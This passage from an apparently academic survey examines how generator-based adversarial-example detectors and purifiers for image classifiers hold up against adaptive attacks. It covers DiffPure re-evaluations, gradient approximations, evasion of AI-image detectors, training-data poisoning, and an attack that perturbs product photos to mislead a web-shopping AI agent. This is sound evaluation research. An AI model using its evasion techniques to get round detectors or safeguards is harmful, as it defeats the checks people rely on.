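Wang and colleagues also compared VASA with other defences on the same attacks. They report 92.9% for VASA on faces altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 28.2% for Defense-GAN and 40.5% for MagNet, an autoencoder-based defence. They call these figures classifier accuracy, but VASA's 99.9% for the fast gradient sign method is higher than the face classifier's 94.7% on clean images. VASA's figures must therefore count rejected images as successes. If Defense-GAN's figures count only correct labels after purification, the comparison is biased in VASA's favour. VASA also did better than two detectors that don't use a generator, one based on rotated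 images and the other on secret test patterns. Those two were trained on Carlini–Wagner examples and tested on DeepFool examples.

Neither 2025 study includes VASA, so it can only be compared roughly with the mirror test, which needs one extra classification per image. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the mirror test missed only 2% of targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks on ImageNet when the attacker didn't know about it, while VASA missed 8% of attacks on faces. The images, classifiers and attack settings differ, so mirroring may not be the better method, but no published comparison shows that VASA's generator is worth the extra computation. When attackers knew about the mirror test, Bahat and colleagues found that every attack got through at first. Concentrating the score on the few most likely classes lowered this to 53%, and the attacks that still succeeded needed changes about ten times as large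 as those of an uninformed attacker.

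## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

A detector can do well in a test only because the attacker never tried to get past it. Han and colleagues' second classifier, for example, did far worse once the attacker took it into account. An adaptive evaluation is meant to reveal this kind of drop, but it can miss one. A weak attack, a faulty gradient or a careless count of successes makes a defence look stronger than it is, while other mistakes make it look weaker.

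### What counts as a successful attack

Let x be an image with true label y. An attack on a guarded classifier f succeeds if the altered image x′ meets three conditions at once:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y, and S(x′) ≤ τ.

Here S is the detector's suspicion score and τ is its alarm threshold. The tester has to fix τ before the attack and report the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything would catch every attack.

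An invented example shows why the conditions belong together. Two attackers each alter 1,000 images:

| | Classifier fooled | Of those, flagged | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who ignores the detector | 990 | 950 | 40 |
| Attacker who targets both | 800 | 300 | 500 |

The second attacker fools the classifier less often but does so undetected more than twelve times as often. A tester who ran only the first attack would report a detection rate of 96%, but the rate against the second attack is 37.5%. Separate averages for the classifier and the detector also don't determine how often an attack defeats both. If an attack fools the classifier on 80% of images and evades the detector on 70%, it could do both on anywhere from 50% to 70% of them.

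### Stating the attacker's knowledge and budget

An evaluation should describe what the attacker knows and can use, because labels such as "white-box" vary in meaning. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested image compression as a defence, and even its "black-box" attacker could have access to the classifier's gradients.

Knowing about the defence can help an attacker a lot. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked an AI agent that had to pick a requested product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change that still left the product recognisable. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages. Each defence lowered accuracy on clean pages by about 3 to 5 points.

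| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression lost about four fifths of its apparent protection, and the first diffusion purifier lost about a third. The figures for diffusion purifiers in the last column are upper limits, because a better attack might lower them further.

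Keeping the defence secret may not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on one purifier and tried them on others that used filtering, compression or diffusion. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. But all the purifiers protected the same classifier, so the purifier was the only part of the system the attacker didn't know. The researchers left out detectors and don't expect attacks to transfer between them in the same way.

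The same study warns against large perturbation budgets because at 16/255, a common limit in transfer tests, an attack may lower accuracy just by spoiling the image. The researchers also counted only images that every system labelled correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes didn't count as successful attacks.

### Defences that fell to better attacks

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods and found a way past all of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven of these owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, random or misleading. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Their attack on Defense-GAN succeeded on 45% of handwritten digits.

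By 2020 it was clear that designers should attack their own defences. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, even though the designers had already tried to attack them. An attack that works on one defence may not suit another, even a closely related one. Räber and colleagues criticise Lee and Kim on this point. Lee and Kim broke a diffusion purifier in 2023 and proposed a better one, but tested the new purifier only with the attack that had broken the old one.

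### Checking the gradients

A gradient-based attack calculates how a small change to the input affects the final decision. With a detector, this calculation has to include inversion, regeneration, classification and the suspicion score. If any step has no usable gradient, or the calculation needs too much memory, the tester has to approximate the gradient.

One common approximation is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the image but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. For a purifier, this function often returns its input unchanged, because the purified image should look like the original. The resulting gradient can still be inaccurate, because a small change to the original can alter the purified image in a quite different way, even when the two images look alike.

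Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, showed how inaccurate this approximation can be. One of their targets was a purifier built on an energy-based model, a network that assigns lower energy to more natural images. The purifier moves an image towards lower energy in 1,500 small, partly random steps. Its designers had reported 54.9% accuracy under a BPDA attack. Du and colleagues trained a version with smoother internal functions because the original was unsuitable for their method. That version had 49.8% accuracy under BPDA and 6.1% under an attack using the full gradient.

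Several checks can reveal a bad gradient:

- On a short version of the pipeline, the tester can compare the gradient with an exact calculation. Du and colleagues found differences of only about one part in a million or less.
- A larger budget should never make the attack less successful, since every smaller change is still allowed.
- With an unlimited budget, the attacker could replace a frog with an unaltered photograph of a truck. If the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 95% of such images should pass. An attack that does much worse than this isn't working properly.

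Detectors that count label changes, such as VASA, have almost no gradient an attacker can use. A tester can optimize the attack against a smoother quantity, such as the average probability of the label over all variations, as long as the tester uses the real detector to check whether the attack succeeded.

An attack that stops too early can fail even with a correct gradient. Lin, Guo and colleagues ran their attacks for 60 steps, then continued to 180 to check whether they were still improving. Räber and colleagues used 10 steps unless they said otherwise. They found that compression models were harder to attack when they produced more realistic images. At 8/255, two models kept about 21% accuracy in their realistic settings, compared with 9% and 12% in their less realistic ones. They argue that bad gradients don't explain the difference. The finding matters for generator-based defences,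 which are also meant to return realistic images, but longer attacks might lower all four figures.

### DiffPure, from 71% to 42%

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds enough noise to an image to mask the attacker's changes and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The classifier receives only the purified image.

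Nie and colleagues computed their gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory but gives only approximate gradients here. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested DiffPure as a baseline for their own purifier in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, and Du and colleagues later attacked DiffPure with full gradients. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that still get the correct label. Every row uses CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

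| Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | APGD, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | BPDA | 81.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | AutoAttack, version for random defences | 66.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | PGD, gradients from a substitute process | 48.0% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | 86.1% |
| Du and colleagues | APGD, full gradients | 42.8% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD, full gradients | 41.8% |

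The often-highlighted fall from 71% to 48% compares results from two different attacks. In Sun and colleagues' results, the closest match to the original test is AutoAttack, with 66.7%. Chance alone could explain that four-point difference from 71% on their 512 test images. Most of the fall therefore came from changing the attack, and DiffPure was probably never as robust as 71%.

With full gradients, PGD and APGD gave almost the same result. The quality of the gradients or the number of steps probably explains most of the gap in the 2025 study, so the gap doesn't show that PGD is a better attack in general.

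The further fall to 42% is less certain. Du and colleagues used 510 images, so each study has a sampling error of about 2.2 points. They also averaged 50 purifications of every attacked image before labeling it. With a single purification, accuracy under PGD was 43.5%, only 4.5 points below the 2025 figure.

DiffPure still offers some protection, since an undefended classifier would get almost every image wrong under such an attack. In Du and colleagues' test, DiffPure kept 77.7% accuracy under an L2 budget of 0.5, which is less than a third of the L2 distance that 8/255 allows.

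On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, robust accuracy was 40.9% in the original paper, 30.3% in Sun and colleagues' test, and 22% in Du and colleagues'. The 2025 attack ran for 20 steps and the 2026 attack for 50. For a second classifier, Du and colleagues found 34%, down from 44.4% in the original paper. Their ImageNet tests used only 100 images, so the drop for the second classifier is about twice its standard error.

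Sun and colleagues also replaced DiffPure's random denoising with deterministic DDIM steps. Accuracy on clean images rose from 89.7% to 91.5%, but robust accuracy fell from 48.0% to 37.5%. Some of DiffPure's robustness apparently came from its randomness, which a detector using deterministic DDIM inversion doesn't have.

### Averaging out randomness

A random defence treats the same image differently each time, so the attacker's gradient is noisy. An attack that uses one random run per step may follow the noise. Both re-evaluations averaged each gradient over 20 runs, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5. Sun and colleagues also tried Diff-PGD, which doesn't average its gradients, and it left 55.0% accuracy. It ran for only five steps, though, so the lack of averaging may not be the main reason accuracy stayed that high.

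The final score needs averaging too. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. With one purification per image, robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 purifications per image, it was 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3%. The last three scores are well above the 42% found on 510 images, although the paper lists a slightly different classifier for this test. Repeated tests on 60 images can give consistent results that are still far from the result on a larger set.

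Averaging doesn't always help the defence, because it moves the answer for each image towards the one the classifier gives for most of its purified copies. In Du and colleagues' tests, averaging raised accuracy under the L2 attack from 70.0% to 77.7%, because the classifier labelled most copies correctly, but lowered it slightly under the stronger attack.

Poor handling of randomness can also exaggerate an attack's success. Kang, Song and Li reported that DiffAttack, their attack on diffusion purifiers (not the attack of the same name in Lorenz and colleagues' tests), reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues saved the adversarial images from Kang, Song and Li's attack and purified each one again, accuracy was 55.5% with one purification and 61.6% with 50.

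They attribute such differences to stopping at the first wrong answer. Suppose each purified copy of an altered image has a 5% chance of getting the wrong label. If an attack runs for 100 steps and makes a new copy at each one, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one copy will be mislabeled. A tester who stops there counts the attack as successful, even though the defended classifier labels the image correctly 95% of the time.

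For some attackers, however, one wrong answer is enough. If they can submit the same image repeatedly, a 5% chance of success per attempt gives them a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. The evaluation should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets.

### What a fair test costs

Defenders can reasonably object that random, many-step defences are hard to evaluate fairly. Du and colleagues' correction of DiffAttack supports this, and so does the amount of computation. If purification takes 100 denoising steps, an attack with 100 steps and 20 random runs at each needs

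100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000

network evaluations per image, before counting the work of computing gradients. Sun and colleagues measured 3.9 seconds for one purification of a CIFAR-10 image. At that speed, the 2,000 purifications would take over two hours per image if they ran one at a time. This is why the tests use a few hundred images instead of the full test set of 10,000. Räber and colleagues left diffusion models out of their experiments because evaluating them at scale was too expensive.

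Memory was the greater obstacle to full gradients. The usual calculation stores the network's internal values for every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. For the energy-based purifier, these values no longer fit on the graphics card beyond 150 of the 1,500 steps. Du and colleagues used gradient checkpointing, which saves only the image after each step and recomputes the internal values as needed. This keeps memory use on the card constant but roughly doubles the running time. An attack of 100 steps can take several days.

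They saved some time by storing the attacked images, which let them repeat the final measurement with different numbers of purifications without running the attack again. For the energy-based purifier, this took 27 seconds per image instead of 13 minutes.

An inversion-based detector can take just as much computation to test. Lorenz and colleagues' detector is deterministic, so the attacker doesn't need to average over random runs, but it uses 2,000 network evaluations per image, so 100 attack steps still take 200,000. If a detector finds the latent code by gradient descent, a full-gradient attack must also compute how changing the input would affect each descent step.

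The computation required may discourage some attackers, but as Räber and colleagues point out, a gradient that is difficult to compute doesn't make a defence robust. An attacker who cares about a single image may be willing to spend days on it, whereas a tester has to attack hundreds.

### From purification to detection

DiffPure's robust accuracy is not a detection rate. A purifier fails if the purified image gets the wrong label. A simple version of Han and colleagues' DiffPure detector compares only the labels before and after purification, so an attacker who wants to evade it needs the image to get the same wrong label both times.

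Fooling the detector is harder than fooling the purified classifier alone, so the best possible attack on the detector can't succeed more often than the best possible attack on the purifier. But nobody knows how strong the best possible attack is. A full-gradient attack that leaves the purified classifier with 42% accuracy doesn't guarantee that 42% of attacks on the detector will fail, because a stronger attack might lower that accuracy.

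Such a detector also raises false alarms when purification changes the label of a clean image. In Du and colleagues' sample, the classifier correctly labelled 95.1% of clean images before purification, 88.8% after one purification and 93.3% when they averaged 50 purifications. At least 6.3% of clean images therefore changed label with one purification, and at least 1.8% with 50. Averaging could make the detector more accurate, but every input would need 50 purifications.

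The evidence about the expected perturbation score is more direct. Sun and colleagues' purifier, SSNI, uses this score to set how much noise to add to each image. They found that the size of the score increased with the attacker's budget under PGD attacks. Lin, Guo and colleagues found an attack for which it hardly increased. The attack made smooth changes to product photos, up to 64/255, without knowledge of the defence. SSNI's noise level was only about 1% higher for the altered photos than for clean ones.

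A detector that relied on the size of the score would probably have missed these changes, even though people could see them. EPS-AD doesn't rely on size alone, so it might do better. Still, results for PGD don't carry over to every kind of change.

### Attacks on inversion and reconstruction

Attackers can also interfere with the inversion itself, as Hong and colleagues did to protect photographs from AI editing. A score for how well the edited image matched the text request fell from 25.0 to 18.3 with one editing method but hardly changed with another.

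The same kind of change could cause false alarms in a detector. Someone could alter harmless images so that they reconstruct badly, and the detector would then reject them or send them to a reviewer. An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm instead needs an image that reconstructs well but that the classifier still mislabels. Hong and colleagues do show that attackers can compute gradients through the whole inversion without running out of memory.

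The two 2026 studies of detectors for AI-generated images used such gradients. *Fragile Reconstruction* tested three detectors on images from four generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each. DIRE measures the pixel error after DDIM inversion and regeneration. LaRE² measures how well a diffusion model predicts noise added to a compressed image, and AEROBLADE uses only the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. Attacks with full knowledge of the detector and a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all three to nearly zero. The study computed gradients with the adjoint method, the same approximation that had made DiffPure look stronger than it was. Approximate gradients are a problem only when an attack fails, so they do not undermine this result.

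*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* tested AEROBLADE and two related detectors, HFI and RDD. These methods treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that an image is generated, so the attack raised the error of generated images until they looked real to the detectors. With perturbations of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUC was generally 0.5 or lower. The tests used 300 generated and 100 real images.

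That attack doesn't carry over directly to detectors of adversarial inputs, because it raises the error and these detectors flag inputs with a high error. The attacker has to change the classifier's decision and keep the error low with a single small perturbation.

*Fragile Reconstruction* suggests that an attacker can also lower the error. Its attacks cut detection accuracy to near zero on equal numbers of real and generated images, so they also made real images look generated. AEROBLADE compares the error with a threshold, so the attacks on it must have lowered the error of most real images. But they didn't have to fool a second classifier, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could meet both conditions within 8/255.

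The transfer results are less worrying for detectors of adversarial inputs than for detectors of generated images. When the attacker knew neither the target's method nor its training data, accuracy fell to about 50%, and the detectors gave nearly all images the same answer. That is a complete failure when the task is to separate real images from generated ones. But if a detector of adversarial inputs responded by flagging everything, it would still block the attack.

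RDD has a second score, which measures how well a diffusion model can denoise the compressed image. This score detected generated images better as the perturbation grew, because the attack moved them away from what the model had learned. Combining it with the reconstruction error made the full detector harder to fool. The attack hadn't targeted the second score, so an attacker who knew about both scores might still succeed.

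Purifying an image before measuring its reconstruction error is unlikely to help. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, purification lowered accuracy on unattacked images to 51% to 63%, because it removed the small differences that the detectors measure. It could also remove the small traces of an attack that a detector of adversarial inputs might rely on. After training on attacked images, LaRE² reached 23% to 90% accuracy under attack, depending on the generator, but DIRE stayed below 4%. For DIRE, the attack typically changed the reconstruction error by about 90% of its original size, which left the detector little to learn from.

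The attack that reduced InvGAN to near chance on CIFAR-10 is closer to the task of detecting adversarial inputs, because it had to get past both the classifier and the reconstruction check. A strong diffusion model might do better than InvGAN's poor generator, and a full-gradient attack on the classifier and detector together would test this.

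## Whether adversarial inputs lie outside what the generator has learned

Most generator-based detectors assume that natural images lie near a thin manifold and that an attack pushes an image off it. They also assume that a generator trained on natural images has learned this manifold, so it will reproduce an attacked image badly or give it a low probability.

If all of this is true, a detector should work on new attacks. The detector may still do well in a test if part of it is false, but there is less reason to expect it to work on attacks outside that test.

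### Why ordinary attacks leave the manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) explains attacks by the manifold's codimension, the number of dimensions in the surrounding space minus the number in the manifold. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, a 30-dimensional manifold would have 3,042 independent directions leading off it. The training images all lie on the manifold and provide little information about those directions, so a classifier that is accurate on the manifold can misclassify points just off it.

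To measure how far an attack moves an image from the manifold, researchers need to know where the manifold is, which nobody knows for photographs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) therefore introduced FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Since the researchers knew the procedure that drew each letter, they could search for the closest image to the attacked one that this procedure could draw. This is inversion with a perfect generator, made easier by fixing the font and the letter at their true values, which a detector wouldn't know.

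Researchers attacked 1,000 test images of letters using projected gradient descent (PGD) with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The closest image on the manifold to each attacked image was almost always the original letter, so the attacks had moved the images off the manifold at nearly a right angle. The result was the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image with a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours.

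The right angle is not very surprising, since attacks seem to leave the manifold mainly because almost every direction leads away from it. The 50 neighbours span at most 50 of the 784 dimensions of an EMNIST image, so even a random change would move the image off this surface by about 97% of the change's length.

This supports the second step of the argument, at least for ordinary attacks on simple images. But if the original image was on the manifold, the adversarial image can't be farther from the manifold than the length of the attacker's change. With a budget of 8/255, that distance is often no larger than a real generator's error on clean images, so an adversarial image can be off the manifold without being detectable.

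### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. They define an adversarial example as an image that the classifier gets wrong even though its original class is still the most probable under the true distribution of images. Changing the latent code of a 5 until the image shows a 6 therefore doesn't produce an adversarial example.

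They trained a separate generator for each class of handwritten characters, clothing and faces. Each generator combined an autoencoder with a GAN's discriminator. They encoded a test image, changed each entry of its code by at most 0.3 to increase the classifier's error, and decoded the result. Because each generator had learned only one class, they assumed that the decoded image still belonged to that class.

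This attack succeeded on every dataset, but its adversarial images were much harder to find than ordinary ones. It removed features such as the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary attacks added what looked like random noise. Some of the images were distorted, especially the faces, so they can't all have been on the true manifold.

The researchers then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training images reduced the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack, but barely changed that of the ordinary attack. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes that a classifier makes on new images. The relationship was weaker for clothing, which they attribute to the generator. Buzhinsky and colleagues' comparison of classifiers supports this conclusion, since resistance to latent changes was associated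 with accuracy on clean images.

A detector that measures distance from the manifold can't recognise these images, because a good generator reproduces them as well as any other natural image. A more accurate classifier makes fewer such errors, but the benefit depends on how close the remaining misclassified images are to ordinary ones.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies this on an artificial dataset whose manifold is known exactly. The data points lie on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere a point belongs to.

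They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones without finding an error. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so it stays on the manifold and keeps its true class. On the inner sphere, this attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

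Part of the explanation is a limit that holds for any classifier. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With n = 500, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million. Making the classifier 100,000 times as accurate therefore little more than doubles the limit.

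The limit is so low because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point is the pole. If the errors covered 1% of the surface and all lay in a single cap around one pole, the cap would still begin only 0.10 above the equator.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on this dataset have no characteristic that distinguishes them from other errors, because most errors are close to some correctly classified point. This is discouraging for detectors. Carlini and Wagner had reached a similar view after experiments on images showed that properties researchers believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

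However, each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so an attacker who stays on it gives up only one direction. If Khoury and Hadfield-Menell are right about images, an attacker who stays on the image manifold gives up nearly all directions.

The limit doesn't carry over to handwritten digits either. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST and was on average 6.59 away from the images. The errors of a real network with an error rate of 0.7% were on average only 1.3 away, much closer than that error rate required.

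Errors on the spheres are avoidable. With unlimited training data, a simpler network suited to the task learned to separate the spheres perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another solution, which connects all points closer than a chosen distance. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a threshold just above 1.41 joins the inner points into one group and leaves the outer ones isolated. The paper argues that this gives a nearly perfect classifier even under attack.

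*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends this kind of limit from spheres to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, if a class takes up enough of the space. A class on a thin manifold takes up almost none of it, so the limit may be too weak to matter for such a class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

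### Generators that give unfamiliar images a high likelihood

The third step assumes that a generator can be used to detect images unlike its training data. Researchers can test this directly with generators that compute a likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to an image. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) did so with Glow, a flow model, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* A flow model converts an image into a code of the same size through invertible steps, which allows the likelihood to be computed exactly.

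They trained Glow on one dataset and computed the likelihood of images from another. The results below are in bits per dimension, on which a lower value means a higher likelihood:

| Training data | New images of the same kind | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave house numbers a higher likelihood than new pictures of animals and vehicles. The difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions, so the typical density was higher by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 3,300. Two other types of model, an autoencoder and one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, failed in the same way. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than house numbers.

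*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) warns of a distribution mismatch in the house-number dataset. The mismatch can't fully explain the failure, which also occurred with images of clothing and digits.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect largely to the lower variance of the unfamiliar images. The normal distribution shows how this can happen. If a code has 100 independent standard normal entries, the all-zero code has the highest density, about e⁵⁰ times that of a typical code, whose Euclidean norm is about 10. But a random draw almost never lands near the all-zero code, so a high density doesn't mean that an image is typical of the model. Smooth images with little contrast can get a high density for a similar reason.

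One reply is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests whether the likelihood is close to its usual value for the training data. This could catch the house numbers, but it fails when unfamiliar images have the usual likelihood. With Glow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 images looked even more typical than new faces, so no threshold could reject them and keep the faces. The paper's main results are for groups of 2, 10 or 25 images, but a detector of adversarial inputs usually has to judge one image at a time.

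None of these experiments used adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacked images have a low likelihood, which is plausible because an ordinary attack adds fine noise that natural images lack. However, an attacker who knows about the likelihood test could try smoother changes, like the smooth attack on product photos that hardly affected SSNI's score.

Most of the detectors in the earlier sections use reconstructions instead of likelihoods, but they have the same problem. A flow reconstructs every image exactly, including pure static, so its reconstruction error is always zero. Riccio and Tonella found that an autoencoder trained on varied photographs can reproduce pictures that make no sense.

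The training data may also contain attacks. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trained diffusion models on datasets containing some adversarial images. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell in direct proportion to the share of attacked training images. If an attacker can alter part of a detector's training data, the generator may learn to reproduce the adversarial images it is meant to expose.

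### Adversarial images made by a generator

An attacker can also use a generator to make the adversarial image. In the simplest case, the attacker generates pictures of frogs and keeps those that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier's error rate is 5%, the attacker keeps about one picture in 20, without adding a perturbation to any of them. Steering the generator towards the classifier's mistakes makes the search faster.

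Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, call their method ScoreAG. It aims to draw an image x of class y that the classifier f labels as another class y′:

p(x | y, f(x) = y′) ∝ p(x | y) · p(f(x) = y′ | x).

The first factor favours images that are likely for the true class under the diffusion model, and the second favours images that the classifier gets wrong. Each factor gives a direction in which to change the image during denoising. A third term can keep the result close to a given photograph.

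In one example, ScoreAG removes a small fish from a picture of a tiger shark, and the classifier's label changes to "hammer shark". One of the pixel values changes by 188/255, far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, but the picture still shows a tiger shark.

*AdvDiffuser*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, makes a small adversarial change after each denoising step. The change is always smaller than the noise the model handles at that step, so later steps can remove whatever looks unnatural. The method can start from pure noise or from a photograph; with a photograph, a mask protects the main object. The generated faces fooled a gender classifier 99.1% of the time, although the classifier had been trained on attacked images and kept 76.5% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The 99.1% figure assumes that the generated faces show the requested sex. It is also not directly comparable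 with the PGD result, because the generated faces had no perturbation budget.

The DiffAttack in Lorenz and colleagues' tests comes from Jianqi Chen and colleagues' *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023). It uses DDIM inversion to turn a photograph into a latent code, searches for a change to the code that misleads a classifier, and regenerates the image. Making variations of a photograph follows the same steps, but without the search.

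An attacker doesn't need to train a special generator for this. According to *AdvDiff* (2023), any pre-trained diffusion model that accepts a class or a prompt can be steered in a similar way. Alotaibi and Ahmed list 18 papers on attacks that use diffusion models against image classifiers. The method in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) won a competition against deepfake detectors by editing inverted codes. In a separate comparison, its images fooled a second network every time, while a pixel attack with a budget of 8/255 and about the same structural similarity to the originals succeeded 15% of the time.

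A generator can produce images that lie off its data manifold. Kollovieh and colleagues describe their results as constrained to this manifold, but pushing an image towards a wrong label can also move it away from anything the model would normally generate. Pei and colleagues edit the code at the first or second of 20 noise levels, which leaves the model only one or two steps to correct an unnatural change. DDIM inversion returns a code for any grid of pixels, so a diffusion model's ability to produce an image is little evidence that the image lies on the manifold, unless the code is also a likely one.

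### Why 99.9% detection leaves the question open

Lorenz and colleagues trained a detector on diffusion reconstructions, and it was 99.9% accurate on DiffAttack. This result seems to support their view that adversarial examples lie off the diffusion model's manifold.

But a classifier's ability to separate two groups doesn't show that one of them lies off the manifold. A good network can separate photos of cats from photos of dogs, though both are natural images. The detector trained on thousands of DiffAttack images and could have used any feature they shared, such as traces of the method or the possible difference in padding. Its poor results on unfamiliar attacks fit this explanation.

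Regeneration may leave such traces even without an attack. One could check this by running clean photographs through DiffAttack's inversion and regeneration without changing their codes. If the detector flagged these images too, it would be responding to the processing. Lorenz and colleagues report no such control.

The attack and the detector also use different generators. DiffAttack uses a latent diffusion model, while the detector's model works on pixels, so an image that is easy to generate with the first may be unusual for the second. An attacker who knew about the detector could use the detector's generator or train against the detector's output. The test used only a fixed set of DiffAttack images, so it doesn't show whether the detector would catch attacks tailored to it.

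### Robust detection implies robust classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) offers a way to check detection claims without relying on the manifold. He treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε.

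Tramèr proves that any such system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

1. If the system accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If not, search for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the system accepts, and output the label of x′.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image x′, but the distance from x to x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The system is robust at that distance and has accepted x′, so its label for x′ is also correct.

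The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. The search also resembles Defense-GAN's search for a nearby image that its generator can produce.

The new classifier is impractically slow. To be sure of finding an accepted image, it would have to search every image within ε/2 of the input, and there is no known efficient way to do this with a neural network. But it needs no more training data than the original system, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computation does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but much less on new ones. A detection claim that implies a far more robust classifier than any known one is therefore suspect, although the theorem doesn't prove it false.

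Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε, if the detector rejects every input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. Searching for such an image is just as slow, and the detector can reject clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

### Checking published claims

To apply the theorem, one needs a false-alarm rate F and a miss rate M at the same threshold, together with the classifier's error rate E on clean images. The system's robust accuracy is then at least

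1 − (F + M + E).

Adding the three rates is pessimistic, because an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector wrongly flags counts twice. This check can't be done from an AUC alone, so it can't be applied to many of the results in the earlier sections.

The first row of the table is Tramèr's own example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues. The other two rows apply the same calculation to the ImageNet detector of Lorenz and colleagues, assuming a clean error rate of 30%, which is usual for the ResNet-18 classifier they attacked.

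| Claimed detection | F + M + E | Implied robust accuracy | Classifier budget | Best classifier for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 4.0 | 20% + 19% + 5% | 56% | 2.0 | 10% |
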